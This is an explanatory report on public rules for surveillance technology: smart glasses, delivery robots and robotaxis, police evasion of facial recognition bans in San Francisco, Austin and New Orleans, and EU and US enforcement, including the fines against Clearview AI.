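The US Department of Homeland Security's proposed budget for 2027 includes money to develop smart glasses for immigration officers. With the glasses, an officer could covertly photograph people in public and run the pictures through face recognition, according to *Senators Markey, Merkley, Colleagues Sound the Alarm on Homeland Security Proposal*, from Senator Jeff Merkley's office. Ten Democratic senators asked the department to abandon the plan. They say the department has already used biometric tools to identify and intimidate protesters, and that the glasses would give it another way to do so.

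Immigration officers already scan faces with a phone app, but they have to hold up the phone, so the person can see that something is happening. Someone who does not know about a scan can hardly object to it or challenge it later. The senators' letter has no legal force, though Congress could refuse the money. The ICE Out of Our Faces Act, which Markey and Merkley had already introduced, would also stop ICE and CBP officers from scanning faces with the glasses, because it bans the software on any device.

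| Rule or proposal | What it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York's state courts | A place | In force since July |
| Oslo's schools | A place | In force since August |
| Norway's temporary ban | Many places | Government plans a bill for spring 2027 |
| SV's proposal in Norway | The product, except as an assistive device | Not adopted |
| California's SB 1130 | Private areas of businesses, disabling the light, and the design of the product | Vetoed |
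| ICE Out of Our Faces Act | A function, for immigration officers | Before Congress |

### Delivery robots

In 2017 Norman Yee, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, proposed a complete ban on delivery robots. He argued that pavements are for people, and worried particularly about children and about old and disabled people who could not easily step aside. He could not get enough support, so in December the board adopted a strict permit scheme instead.

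The scheme allowed three robots per company and nine in the whole city. Companies could use them only for testing, at up to 3 miles an hour, on wide pavements in industrial areas with few pedestrians. A person had to stay within 30 feet of each robot, which removed most of the benefit of using one.

San Francisco's permit rules for delivery robots were close to a ban. The city did not issue its first permit until August 2019, to the delivery company Postmates. By then another company, Starship, had put about 25 robots on a single university campus in Virginia. The rules kept San Francisco's pavements clear, but so few robots ran there that nobody could learn much about how dangerous or useful they were.

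A city in Texas almost certainly could not copy this scheme. A 2019 state law lets delivery robots use pavements at up to 10 miles an hour if they give way to pedestrians and carry their owner's contact details. Cities may not regulate the robots in ways inconsistent with that law, and a limit of nine robots would almost certainly conflict with it. Robot companies get one set of rules for the whole state, but a city with narrow, crowded pavements has to accept the same rules as a suburb.

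Some cities are now interested in raising money from delivery robots. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) describes ideas for doing this and for using the robots' data to improve pavements for pedestrians. The revenue could pay for repairs that wheelchair users need, but a city that relied on it would be less willing to limit the number of robots.

Cities can also ban a particular kind of robot, as Atlanta's council did in October 2026 when it prohibited armed ones (Ritchie, 2026, *Atlanta City Council halts 'robots with guns,' endorses Starbucks boycott*). Like a ban on face recognition, this forbids one use of a machine without restricting its other uses, though a gun is much easier to see than face recognition software.

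### Who licenses driverless vehicles

In the United States, the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles, and manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles comply. States decide whether a vehicle may drive on their roads without a person at the wheel. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for driverless cars, and the state's utilities commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. San Francisco's officials objected in August 2023 when the commission let two companies run paid services around the clock, but the city had no veto. Texas has barred its cities from regulating driverless vehicles since 2017.

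In the EU, a vehicle needs technical approval under common European rules, and each country decides where and how it may operate. In Germany, a federal agency licenses the vehicle and state authorities approve its operating area. Britain gives local authorities more power over driverless taxis. Under a 2024 law, a company can get a permit for a taxi-like service only with the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. A British city can therefore keep driverless taxis out by refusing consent, a power San Francisco does not have.

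### The attempt in Minneapolis

In 2026 the Minneapolis council tried to stop driverless taxis by passing an ordinance that requires a person in every autonomous vehicle while it operates. Waymo, Google's sister company, was testing its cars in the city at the time. Supporters cited safety and the jobs of Uber and Lyft drivers, according to MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026). Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles* that the proposal required companies to pay these "safety monitors" at least a minimum wage. The ordinance did not ban the cars, but having to pay someone to sit in each one removes the main financial advantage of automation.

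Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the Minneapolis ordinance, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoes driverless rideshare ordinance*. The council failed to override him, FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* (2026) reported on 15 October. In neighbouring St Paul, the council president, Rebecca Noecker, proposed that the city's planning commission study the vehicles before suggesting rules on safety, data-sharing and worker protection, according to MPR News' *St. Paul council members join Minneapolis in push for regulating driverless rideshare* (2026). That is slower, but it would separate objections that call for different rules. For example, a monitor might prevent some crashes, but drivers who lose their jobs to driverless cars need a different kind of help.

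San Diego's council called for more safeguards for driverless taxis in September, after the vehicles had obstructed emergency crews elsewhere (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*). The state issues the permits, so the council could do little more than ask for these safeguards.

Opponents of driverless taxis in Massachusetts succeeded without passing a ban. The governor's office had planned to legalise the taxis through an economic development bill, but dropped the provision after objections from unions, including one that represents over 70,000 drivers, according to *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026). Where companies need new legislation before they can start, opponents only have to prevent a vote, whereas opponents in Minneapolis needed nine of the council's 13 members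 to override a veto.

Driverless cars film everything around them, so banning the cars would also remove their cameras from the road. Bloomberg reported that by 2023, police in San Francisco and in Maricopa County, Arizona, had obtained at least nine search warrants for Waymo's video. The usual rules on driverless vehicles don't prevent police from obtaining this video. San Francisco police can still watch it, but the city's ban on face recognition should stop them from searching it by face.

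### Which rules can be checked by looking

Permit rules for roads and pavements are the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether a car has someone in the driver's seat or a robot is on a street where it is not allowed. A permit number on the side would let people identify the operator when they complain. But bystanders cannot see what the software does with the faces it films or who receives the video, so a city that wants to control these has to set limits in the permit and inspect the company's records.

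Staff can see when someone breaks a venue's ban on smart glasses, provided they can tell them from ordinary ones. Courts can check for them more easily because they already search visitors. Cinema ushers don't search people and have to spot the glasses in the dark, while parks have no door where staff could check visitors. As the frames become thinner, such rules will depend more on wearers' honesty.

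Regulators can check a design rule, such as a compulsory recording light, by testing glasses bought from a shop. The light is less useful on the street, where a bystander who sees it off cannot tell whether the glasses have stopped recording or the wearer has paid someone $60 to disable it. A ban on identification is the hardest to check, because glasses look the same whether or not they recognise faces. Norway's plan to keep the glasses out of whole categories of places avoids this difficulty, but it would also ban them there for people who never intended to identify anyone.

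## How bans are evaded and how breaches come to light

A passer-by cannot tell an ordinary street camera from one that recognises faces, because the difference is in the software. Police in Dallas, Texas, use Verkada cameras, which have built-in face recognition. The department says it does not use that function and does not plan to, according to the Dallas Observer. In February 2026 Houlton, a small town in Maine, gave up Verkada's technology to settle with residents who were concerned that it broke state law. People can usually find out which cameras their town has bought, but they need the department's internal records to prove that someone has switched on face recognition or added it in a software update.

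Police can also break a ban without owning any face recognition software, by sending a photograph to someone who does.

### Requests to other police forces

San Francisco police asked outside agencies for at least five facial recognition searches after the city's ban took effect in July 2019. Austin police received the results of at least 13 such searches after that city's 2020 ban. MacMillan (2024) revealed both in the Washington Post.

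The San Francisco figure comes from the San Francisco Police Department's (2023) report to the Board of Supervisors. Two officers made the requests in 2020 and 2021, while investigating two robberies, an assault and a stabbing. Most went to a fusion centre, an office where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence, and one went to police in neighbouring Daly City. None produced a match. In the stabbing case, a San Francisco officer recognised the suspect after the department circulated ordinary bulletins.

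The first officer may not have known the rule, since the department held its first training on the ordinance in September 2020, four months after those requests. The second officer had less excuse, because a bulletin in January 2021, five months before the stabbing requests, had told all staff that they also could not use face recognition results from outside agencies. A police spokesman accepted that the requests broke the ordinance but would not say whether the department had disciplined anyone.

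Austin police emailed police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away, at least six times between May 2022 and January 2024 to ask for a face search. In at least seven other cases, Leander sent results without a clear request. One Leander officer with access to Clearview AI ran most of the searches, and Austin detectives shared his name with each other. Some of the results seem to have helped. One Austin officer replied, "That's him!", and the man in the pictures was later charged with aggravated assault.

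MacMillan got the Austin emails through public records requests and from anonymous sources. The San Francisco report came from Brian Hofer, who helped draft that city's ordinance and runs Secure Justice, a group that monitors police surveillance.

Secure Justice sued San Francisco in July 2024, alleging many breaches of the city's facial recognition ban over four years, according to KALW's *A recent lawsuit claims SFPD is violating facial recognition bans* (2024). The group also accuses the police of failing to submit policies for 42 surveillance tools, as Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reports. The police had answered a similar complaint in *San Francisco Administrative Code 19B.8 (a)- Allegation of 19B Violation* (2023). They said that the city's technology committee, with three full-time staff, would have had to process reports and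 policies for more than 180 technologies in about six months. That workload is a fair excuse for late paperwork, but it is irrelevant to the alleged face searches.

According to 48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?*, Hofer said in mid-2026 that the case was still going on. No court appears to have ruled by early December.

A detective can also get a face search without asking for one. In 2020 San Francisco police circulated a picture of a man suspected of firing a gun, and the fusion centre replied with a name it had found using face recognition. Police said several officers had already recognised him. The centre's director, Mike Sena, told The Markup that the centre runs a face search whenever it receives an identification request.

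Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, told MacMillan that police commonly used such bulletins to get searches they could later deny requesting. The police spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". Boudin may be wrong about the motive, but if the centre searches every photograph it receives, any bulletin that reaches it has the same effect as a request.

### Exceptions in the wording

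The officers' requests broke the rules in San Francisco and Austin, but they might have been legal in some other cities. The Markup examined 17 bans and found six cities where officials said police could still get information from face recognition: Pittsburgh, Boston, Alameda in California, Madison in Wisconsin, and Northampton and Easthampton in Massachusetts.

Pittsburgh's ordinance does not affect technology that another government body operates. Ricky Burgess, a councillor who voted for it under protest, called it "window dressing" because the city's police could still use Pennsylvania's system. A police spokesperson later told MacMillan that the department does not use face recognition.

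Officials in the smaller cities disagreed about whose matches they could accept. Easthampton police said they could use a match from another police force but not from a business, while Madison police said they could accept matches from businesses. Alameda's assistant city manager expected to be able to turn to the FBI during a crime spree.

Northampton's police chief thought her officers were allowed to use face recognition matches from agencies and businesses. Chad Marlow of the ACLU replied that the city's law forbids police to spend any resources on face recognition, including staff time, and has no exceptions. Marlow's interpretation seems better, since an officer has to spend time reading a match and following it up. But a court will settle the point only if someone learns of a match and sues.

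The Markup's study shows what officials believed they were allowed to do. It does not show how often they did it.

### New Orleans and Project NOLA

New Orleans banned police use of face recognition in December 2020, then replaced the ban with looser rules in 2022 at the request of Mayor LaToya Cantrell. *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) reports that the new rules allowed searches only in specific cases involving violent crime. Police could search only after an incident and with a supervisor's approval, according to *Project NOLA's facial recognition push raises legal and civil rights questions* (Biometric Update).

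Bryan Lagarde, a former New Orleans police officer, runs Project NOLA, a private nonprofit camera network that he says has used live identification since 2022. According to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025), the network had about 5,000 cameras on homes, businesses and churches by September 2025, and about 200 of them could recognise faces. The watchlist contained roughly 250 people. SecurityInfoWatch's *Who Controls Live Facial Recognition?* reports that some were wanted by police and that Project NOLA itself considered others to be involved in violent crime. When a camera detected a possible match, an app alerted police officers on their phones.

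The department had no contract with Project NOLA. Stanley (2026) reports in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, published by the ACLU, that the alerts still played a role in dozens of arrests over about two years and that nobody told the people arrested. Lagarde says he was always open about the technology. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana argues, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2025), that the 2022 ordinance never allowed live identification by an outside organisation.

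Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick stopped the alerts in April 2025, after discovering that some officers had downloaded the app, ALT 92.3 reports. The Washington Post was already asking about the alerts. ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* says the pause began in the district that includes the French Quarter and spread to the whole city a few weeks later.

Police made an exception to the pause the following month. Ten men escaped from the city's jail on 16 May, and Kirkpatrick said her department had used face recognition that day to identify one of them. She then asked the council for wider powers. A proposed ordinance would have let the police or an outside operator run live identification, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans to vote on nation’s first real-time facial recognition policing program*, but its sponsor withdrew it in August 2025.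 Project NOLA continued to send matches to the state police and federal agencies, which the city's existing ordinance does not bind.

Matthew Wollenweber, a privacy researcher, obtained emails showing that some New Orleans officers were still sending Lagarde photographs of suspects in November 2025, seven months after the pause. In one, Lagarde told a detective that he had reactivated her account. Wollenweber filed a complaint, but the department dismissed it, saying that sending such requests was not a "use" of face recognition. That reading would let officers avoid the council's limits by having a civilian run their searches.

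Stanley concedes that he has no proof of use after November 2025, because Wollenweber received no later records. The 2022 rules appear to have remained in force in early December 2026, so the council has still not authorised live alerts.

### Searching stored video

Project NOLA says it keeps its video for 30 days. Stanley reports that its operators can enter a picture of a person and find every recording in which that person appears. New Orleans officers have used this search to trace what suspects did before their arrest. One officer wrote that he wanted video of a man wearing a particular beige bag before a robbery.

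A ban on live identification alone, such as the AI Act's, would not stop searches of recorded video. These can be even more intrusive, because a live alert gives one location, while a month of video can show where someone works, worships and spends the night. The same recordings could reveal whom they regularly meet, although Stanley knows of no report that Project NOLA analyses this automatically.

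Police may have good reason to find out where a robbery suspect was just before the robbery. Wollenweber worries that they can also start with a person they have arrested, perhaps by mistake or at a demonstration, and look back for any sign of wrongdoing. A legislature that wants to allow the first search but not the second could require evidence of a specific crime. It could also make owners delete video sooner, which would be easier to check than an officer's reasons for searching.

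### How breaches come to light

Public records requests have produced much of the best evidence, but police can delay their responses. After the 2020 gun case in San Francisco, EFF asked for the police department's records on face recognition and waited for months, according to Techdirt's *San Francisco Public Records Task Force Threatens PD With Sanctions*. EFF reported that the city's records task force eventually ordered the police to comply within five days.

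Requesters also have to know what to ask for. In *Facial recognition audit logs/usage statistics (Austin Police Department)*, Feathers asked for logs of face searches and got nothing, presumably because the department had no system of its own. MacMillan found the evidence in officers' emails. Private networks are even harder to investigate because open-records laws generally do not apply to them. Wollenweber relied on the police department's copies of its correspondence with Project NOLA.

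Investigating surveillance takes time that few people have. The Lens' *Neighborhoods Watched* describes how journalists spent a year obtaining and reading thousands of documents to map surveillance in New Orleans. They published in October 2021. By Lagarde's account, Project NOLA began live identification later, so uncovering it would have required a new investigation.

Defence lawyers see the evidence in individual cases, but police reports rarely mention face recognition. Miami police used it to arrest protesters but wrote in their reports only that they had identified the suspects by "investigative means". The Markup found that the defence lawyers did not know face recognition had been used until NBC's reporters contacted them.

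Civil lawsuits can force officers to answer questions under oath. San Francisco police said they had obtained access to a private camera network during protests in 2020 and had never watched it. But in a lawsuit over the cameras, EFF obtained testimony that an officer had repeatedly viewed the network during the eight days of access. The protesters' side lost the case and the appeal, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

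Audits can find misuse that no outsider suspected. In May 2026 a routine audit by San Francisco police found nearly 300 improper searches of the city's number-plate database over the previous year. Auditors could find these searches because officers had made them in the department's own system, which would not have recorded an email to Daly City.

Whistleblowers can reveal information that isn't in any log. For example, only someone inside a department is likely to know about a request made by telephone. Anonymous sources supplied some of MacMillan's Austin documents.

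Public registers are more useful for finding equipment than for finding breaches. The San Francisco Police Department publishes an inventory of its surveillance tools, but the inventory cannot show what the department borrows. The same page links to the department's report on the five outside searches. That disclosure came late. The police told the supervisors in February 2023, but the lawsuit says Secure Justice had received documents about outside searches in 2021, according to 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF’s law that controls police surveillance* (2025). The AI Act's register is even less useful to outsiders, who cannot see its section on police systems.

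### Ways to close the gaps

Councils often try to control surveillance by requiring approval for purchases. This works when a department wants its own system, but Austin apparently didn't have to buy anything for the searches in Leander. In New Orleans, the nonprofit bought and placed the cameras, Bolts reports. Departments may also bypass the normal budget process. New York's police paid for and adopted surveillance systems without the public oversight that cities usually require, according to *A look at how the NYPD built its surveillance system* (Aronczyk, 2026).

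The City of Austin's *Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Act* (2026) called for an ordinance covering how departments use surveillance technology as well as how they acquire it. Departments must also get approval before they use tools they already own for a new purpose or share surveillance data with other agencies, according to Strategic Partnerships' *Austin adopts TRUST Act as Texas cities split on license plate readers*.

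Emailing a still from a security camera to Leander might count as sharing data under the TRUST Act, but a detective who ignored the 2020 ban could ignore this rule too. The annual reports may do more good, because a department must disclose in them whether anyone broke the rules, and one that hid a known breach would be misleading the council.

Search logs are a stronger safeguard if the people checking compliance can read them. Any log of the Austin searches would have been in Leander's Clearview account, which Austin's auditors could not access. A city cannot make neighbouring cities keep records or hand them over, but a state could require every police force to log who asked for a search and why.

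A log must also identify the user. Wollenweber found that people shared passwords and accounts on Project NOLA's system, so a record of searches might not show who made them. According to the website Kurrant, Dallas police say that switching on the cameras' face recognition would leave an entry in an audit log. The log would benefit residents only if someone independent checked it.

In Austin, a permanent log of number-plate reader searches was not enough to bring misuse to light. The supplier, Flock Safety, keeps a record of every search indefinitely, according to The Daily Texan's *Austin to end license plate data collection program following audit, community pushback* (2025). The city auditor reviewed the programme in May 2025, but the report left out searches that broke police department rules. Emails revealed those searches, The Austin Chronicle reported in *Emails reveal improper use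 by APD of license plate reader program*.

Telling defendants that police used face recognition in their case would expose searches that lead to charges. At least two men were awaiting trial in 2024 after Leander's searches picked them out for Austin police. But disclosure would have revealed none of San Francisco's five known searches, because those identified nobody. Disclosure also depends on detectives telling prosecutors. Boudin said he was wary of cases that might rest on illegally obtained information, which suggests even the district attorney could not be sure where a lead had come from.

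EFF recommends a ban on using results obtained elsewhere. Such a ban did not stop officers in San Francisco and Austin from asking for these results, but it meant that San Francisco's department had to admit a violation. Police in Pittsburgh could have defended the same request as lawful.

Suppliers have not stopped police agencies from sharing facial recognition results either. Clearview forbids police to share access with other agencies, and in 2023 it told customers that it would restrict the export of results, but the Leander officer appears to have continued copying images into emails.

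Bulletins remain the hardest loophole to close, because police have good reasons to circulate a suspect's picture. A city could require each bulletin to tell recipients not to run a face search. A fusion centre might ignore the instruction, but the department could no longer plausibly claim to be surprised by the resulting match.

### How many breaches there are and whether bans reduce use

The known breaches are a minimum. MacMillan's figures cover only two of the roughly two dozen cities with bans. Searches that find nobody leave little trace, and New Orleans officers communicated with Project NOLA partly by calling and texting on their personal phones.

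Even the well-documented cases are hard to count. The San Francisco police report mentions four requests, but one covered two crimes, which makes five searches. Biometric Update puts the number at six. Hofer says the city has violated its surveillance ordinance at least 60 times, but that total includes missing paperwork, so it is not a count of illegal face searches.

Nobody has published a study comparing police use before and after these bans, but Austin can be roughly compared with Dallas, which has no ban. Dallas police ran 156 Clearview searches between October 2024 and December 2025, Kurrant reports. That is about 11 a month, compared with fewer than one a month in the Austin records. At Dallas's rate, Austin police would have run about 220 searches in the 20 months the emails cover.

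Dallas has more people than Austin, and its figure is a full count by the department. But even after adjusting for population, the two cities' search rates would be equal only if MacMillan had missed more than nine in ten of Austin's searches, which is possible but seems unlikely. Dallas also limited its searches to serious offences and required a supervisor's approval, so a city with neither a ban nor such a policy might run many more.

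A ban seems to reduce use mainly by making each search more trouble. An Austin detective had to find an officer in another town who was willing to run the search as a favour, send a photograph and wait, whereas officers in New Orleans only had to download an app. The Austin requests also usually left a record in the form of an email.

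## Who enforces the bans and what penalties they can impose

In the EU, regulators are usually responsible for acting on illegal face searches. They can impose very large fines on companies, but in some countries they cannot fine the police. In the United States, enforcement more often depends on the person harmed, who has to hire a lawyer and sue.

### Who handles a breach in Europe

Each EU country had to name a market surveillance authority by 2 August 2025 to enforce the AI Act, including the bans in Article 5. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points still had entries for only eight of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The list is a rough guide to which countries can enforce the Act, because a country can name a contact point without giving it staff or powers. In a letter filed in Estonia's document register, the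 European Commission asked for the names of the authorities, their funding and staffing, and the national rules on penalties.

*Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025) found that most governments have assigned enforcement to existing bodies. Data protection authorities often have part of this role, but some countries left them out. In those countries, someone who objects to a street camera may have to complain to one regulator about the AI Act and to another about data protection.

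Anyone may complain to the market surveillance authority, whether or not a camera scanned them. If a commuter discovers that police are running live face recognition at her station, in a country whose parliament has never authorised it, and she complains, the authority can demand the force's documents, inspect the system, order the police to stop and begin penalty proceedings. The police have a right to be heard and can appeal to a court. But the AI Act only requires the authority to take her complaint into account, not to give her a decision.

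She can also complain to the data protection authority, and take the authority to court if it has told her nothing after three months. Or she can sue the police directly. The Commission's guidelines on the bans say that people affected can rely on Article 5 in national courts and ask for an interim injunction. An injunction may be the quickest way to stop a camera, but she would have to pay for the case.

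A police camera at a station is a matter for the national authority, so the European Commission can do little for someone who complains about one. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the Commission opened a public complaints tool in August 2026, but only for cases that fall to the EU's own AI Office. The Commission's new fining power applies to companies that supply AI models, and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

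### The fine, and whether police can receive one

The maximum fine for breaching Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €1 billion can therefore be fined up to €70 million. One with a turnover of €200 million can be fined up to €35 million, because 7% of its turnover is only €14 million. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million can be fined at most €700,000.

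These fines may not apply to police who break the ban on live identification, which covers the police and anyone working for them but not their suppliers. The AI Act lets each country decide how far to fine its own public bodies, and if a country chooses not to, its police face no fine for breaking the ban.

EU data protection law already gave governments the same choice over whether public authorities can be fined. Sweden lets its regulator fine them up to 10 million kronor (about €900,000), while Germany and Spain generally exempt them.

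Regulators in Sweden and Finland penalised police differently for much the same conduct. Swedish officers had used Clearview AI without authorisation. In February 2021 the Swedish regulator fined the police authority 2.5 million kronor, told it to train its staff, and ordered it to get the data it had sent to Clearview deleted as far as possible. A Finnish police unit had tried out Clearview while investigating child abuse. Finnish law did not allow fines against public authorities, so the Finnish police got a reprimand that September and an order to ask Clearview to erase the data.

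The fine did not clearly achieve more. A fine on the police moves public money from one state account to another, and no officer pays it. It probably embarrasses a police chief more than a reprimand does, but the practical changes came from the orders to delete data and train staff, which a regulator can issue without any power to fine.

### Denmark's inspections

Denmark was one of the first countries to prepare to enforce Article 5. Its supplementary AI law of May 2025 so far deals only with the banned practices, according to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). The digital minister, Olsen, told parliament that the bill included powers to demand information, carry out inspections, publish decisions and impose temporary bans (*Skriftlig fremsættelse*, 2025).

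Danish law divides enforcement of the bans between authorities. *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5* (2025), a guide by Denmark's agency for digital government, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, explains that the agency enforces the bans on manipulation, social scoring, the scraping of facial images and emotion recognition at work. The data protection authority enforces the bans on biometric categorisation and the prediction of crime from personality.

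Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) announced in September 2026 that the agency had finished its first inspections for banned AI, in industries including telemarketing. Telemarketing is a sensible place to start because call centres can buy software that analyses employees' voices for anger or boredom, which Article 5 forbids. As of early December 2026, neither these inspections nor any others under Article 5 in the EU appear to have led to a fine.

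Denmark's enforcement of Article 5 is the most advanced in the EU, but its inspections cannot have enforced the ban on live identification, which does not apply there because of Denmark's opt-out.

B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that Denmark had no authority or complaint route, apparently for the transparency rules that took effect that month. Those rules matter in public places because they require a shop to tell customers if its cameras analyse their emotions. In October, Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that critics within the EU had faulted the pace and resourcing of the Commission's enforcement.

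### When a government is the offender

A national regulator can do little if a national law breaches Article 5, as opponents said Hungary's rules on banned marches did. The Commission can bring an infringement case, starting with a letter of formal notice that normally gives the government two months to answer. If the answer does not satisfy the Commission, it can send a reasoned opinion, which is a formal demand to comply, and then go to the Court of Justice. A first judgment only declares the breach, so if the government ignores it, the Commission has to return to the Court to ask for a financial penalty.

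Each step is optional for the Commission, and nobody can force it to begin. Two letters about waste rules give an idea of the pace. The European Commission's *December infringements package* (2025) records a letter to Belgium for failing to write EU waste law correctly into its own law. In July 2026, the European Commission (2026) sent Finland a similar letter, only the first step in the process, six years after the July 2020 deadline for adopting the rules.

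A politically urgent case may not move much faster. In July 2021 the Commission opened proceedings against Hungary over its law on showing homosexuality to minors, which police later used to prohibit Budapest Pride. The Court had still not ruled when the march took place in June 2025.

The penalties are serious but can take years to impose. In June 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for ignoring a 2020 judgment on asylum. If a government refuses to pay, the Commission can deduct the penalties from the country's EU funds.

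For a faster result, the Commission can ask the Court for an interim order while a case is pending, and the Court can add daily penalties if the government disobeys. Poland ignored such an order about the disciplining of judges in July 2021, and by the end of October it owed €1 million a day. An interim order against face recognition at a march could in principle come soon enough to have an effect. The Commission does not appear to have opened any infringement case over Article 5.

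### The European cases against Clearview AI

Europe's longest record of enforcement against face recognition concerns Clearview AI, and it is discouraging. The company argued that the GDPR did not apply to its database of scraped photographs because it had no office or customers in the EU. Regulators replied that the GDPR also covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in Europe.

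| Country | Year | Decision | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (Hamburg) | 2021 | Delete the template of one man who complained | None |
| Italy | 2022 | Stop collecting, and delete data on people in Italy | €20 million |
| Britain | 2022 | Stop collecting, and delete data on UK residents | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | Stop collecting, and delete data on people in Greece | €20 million |
| France | 2022 and 2023 | Stop collecting, and delete data on people in France | €20 million, then €5.2 million for not complying |
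| Austria | 2023 | Delete the complainant's data | None |
| Netherlands | 2024 | End the violations | €30.5 million, and up to €5.1 million more for not complying |

The Italian, Greek, French and Dutch regulators largely agreed that Clearview had no legal basis for collecting images of people's faces and did not properly answer people who asked what it held on them. They fined it about €96 million in total, but none appears to have collected any of the money.

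In October 2023, a British tribunal overturned the 2022 fine against Clearview because the company's customers were foreign police and security agencies, whose activities the tribunal considered outside the regulator's reach. A higher tribunal reversed that decision two years later and sent the case back, so more than three years after the fine it was still undecided whether Clearview owed anything.

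A regulator can normally collect a fine from a local company by seizing its bank account or property. Clearview has neither in Europe, so a European authority would need help from an American court. American courts often enforce foreign judgments between private parties, but they traditionally do not collect other countries' taxes or fines, and most state laws on foreign judgments expressly exclude fines and penalties. Clearview's chief legal officer called the Dutch decision "unenforceable", and so far the Dutch authority has not collected the fine.

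France's experience shows that bigger fines do not help when the regulator cannot collect them. The French regulator gave Clearview two months to comply, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day after that. Clearview did not show that it had complied, so the regulator added €5.2 million to the penalties it already could not collect.

Compensation might be easier to enforce in the United States than a fine, since American courts are more willing to enforce an award to a private person. The people suing would still have to convince the American court that a European court had jurisdiction over Clearview. Clearview may also have little money to collect. When Americans brought a class action over the same database, the company could not afford an ordinary settlement, and in March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gave them a 23% stake in it instead of cash.

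Regulators and campaigners have therefore turned to the people who run Clearview. The Dutch authority said it was looking into whether it could hold directors personally liable. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. Prosecutors would have to take up the case first, but a conviction could make it risky for the managers to travel to Europe, which might worry them more than another unpaid fine.

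Regulators have had more success with Clearview's customers than with the company itself. The Swedish police were within their regulator's reach, had money to pay a fine and were legally bound to obey. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could expect heavy fines if they used the service. The AI Act's ban on scraping faces will probably work in the same way. The threat of a €35 million fine should deter suppliers with European assets, but those without them could disregard it, as Clearview has disregarded the GDPR.

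### Lawsuits against American agencies

Most American cities with bans have no regulator like those in Europe, so enforcement depends heavily on who can sue. The main federal civil rights statute lets people sue over violations of the Constitution and federal law, but not over breaches of a city ordinance. Unless the ordinance itself includes a right to sue, a resident who can prove that a search violated it may be unable to take the case to court.

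Where people or groups have a right to sue, they first have to learn of the breach. They can win much less from a city than Illinois residents can claim from companies. Residents would therefore rarely sue for the money, and privacy groups bring most of these cases.

The lawsuits have had mixed results. Secure Justice sued San Francisco, and more than two years later the court had apparently not ruled. The residents of Houlton, Maine, reached a settlement over Verkada cameras much sooner. A small town has little reason to spend money defending a camera system, while San Francisco has a large legal department.

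People can also sue successfully without a ban. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested after a false face recognition match, sued under the US Constitution and a state civil rights law. In June 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and accepted the limits on arrest warrants. It also agreed to review the cases since 2017 in which its police had used face recognition to obtain a warrant. Williams knew about the match, and so could sue, only because a detective accidentally revealed it during questioning.

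California forbids its police to share data from number-plate readers with agencies outside the state. Residents of Marin County sued their sheriff in 2021 for doing so, and the following year he agreed to stop sharing the data with federal and out-of-state agencies. Because a specific statute banned the sharing, the residents did not have to show that anyone had arrested or even stopped them.

### Keeping an illegal match out of court

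A defendant's best remedy is suppression, in which the judge excludes the evidence from the trial. The defendant first has to learn of the search, usually from the prosecution's files. Without the match and the evidence that followed from it, the case may fail. A detective who expects to lose the case this way has a strong reason not to run the search.

Police who break a city ban run a limited risk of having their evidence excluded, because American courts exclude evidence mainly for breaches of the Constitution. In *Virginia v. Moore* (2008), police had arrested a driver for an offence that state law required them to handle with a summons, and then found cocaine on him. The Supreme Court unanimously let prosecutors use the cocaine as evidence, because the arrest broke only state law. By the same reasoning, a face recognition search that breaks only a city ordinance gives a defendant no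 federal ground for excluding the evidence. A state legislature can require exclusion under state law, and Maine's law makes face recognition data inadmissible if officials obtain it in breach of that law.

Defendants' known successes in court come from places without a ban. In January 2025 a judge in Cleveland excluded the main evidence in a murder case, including a gun, because detectives had relied on a Clearview match to get a search warrant and had not disclosed the match to the judge who signed it. Prosecutors appealed, and a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts. Later that year a New York judge dismissed the case against a student protester, Zuhdi Ahmed, after his lawyers found out that police had identified him through a fire marshal with access to Clearview.

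If the accused man in the Cleveland case was the murderer, excluding the gun because of the detectives' fault may have helped him escape conviction. A court order against the department would avoid that problem, but it would give the defendant little reason to reveal the breach.

### Discipline, attorneys general and money

Police departments can discipline officers on their own, but only if they discover the breach and are willing to acknowledge it. Discipline does not directly benefit the victim. Officers in San Francisco and New Orleans who requested face searches from outside their departments do not appear to have been disciplined.

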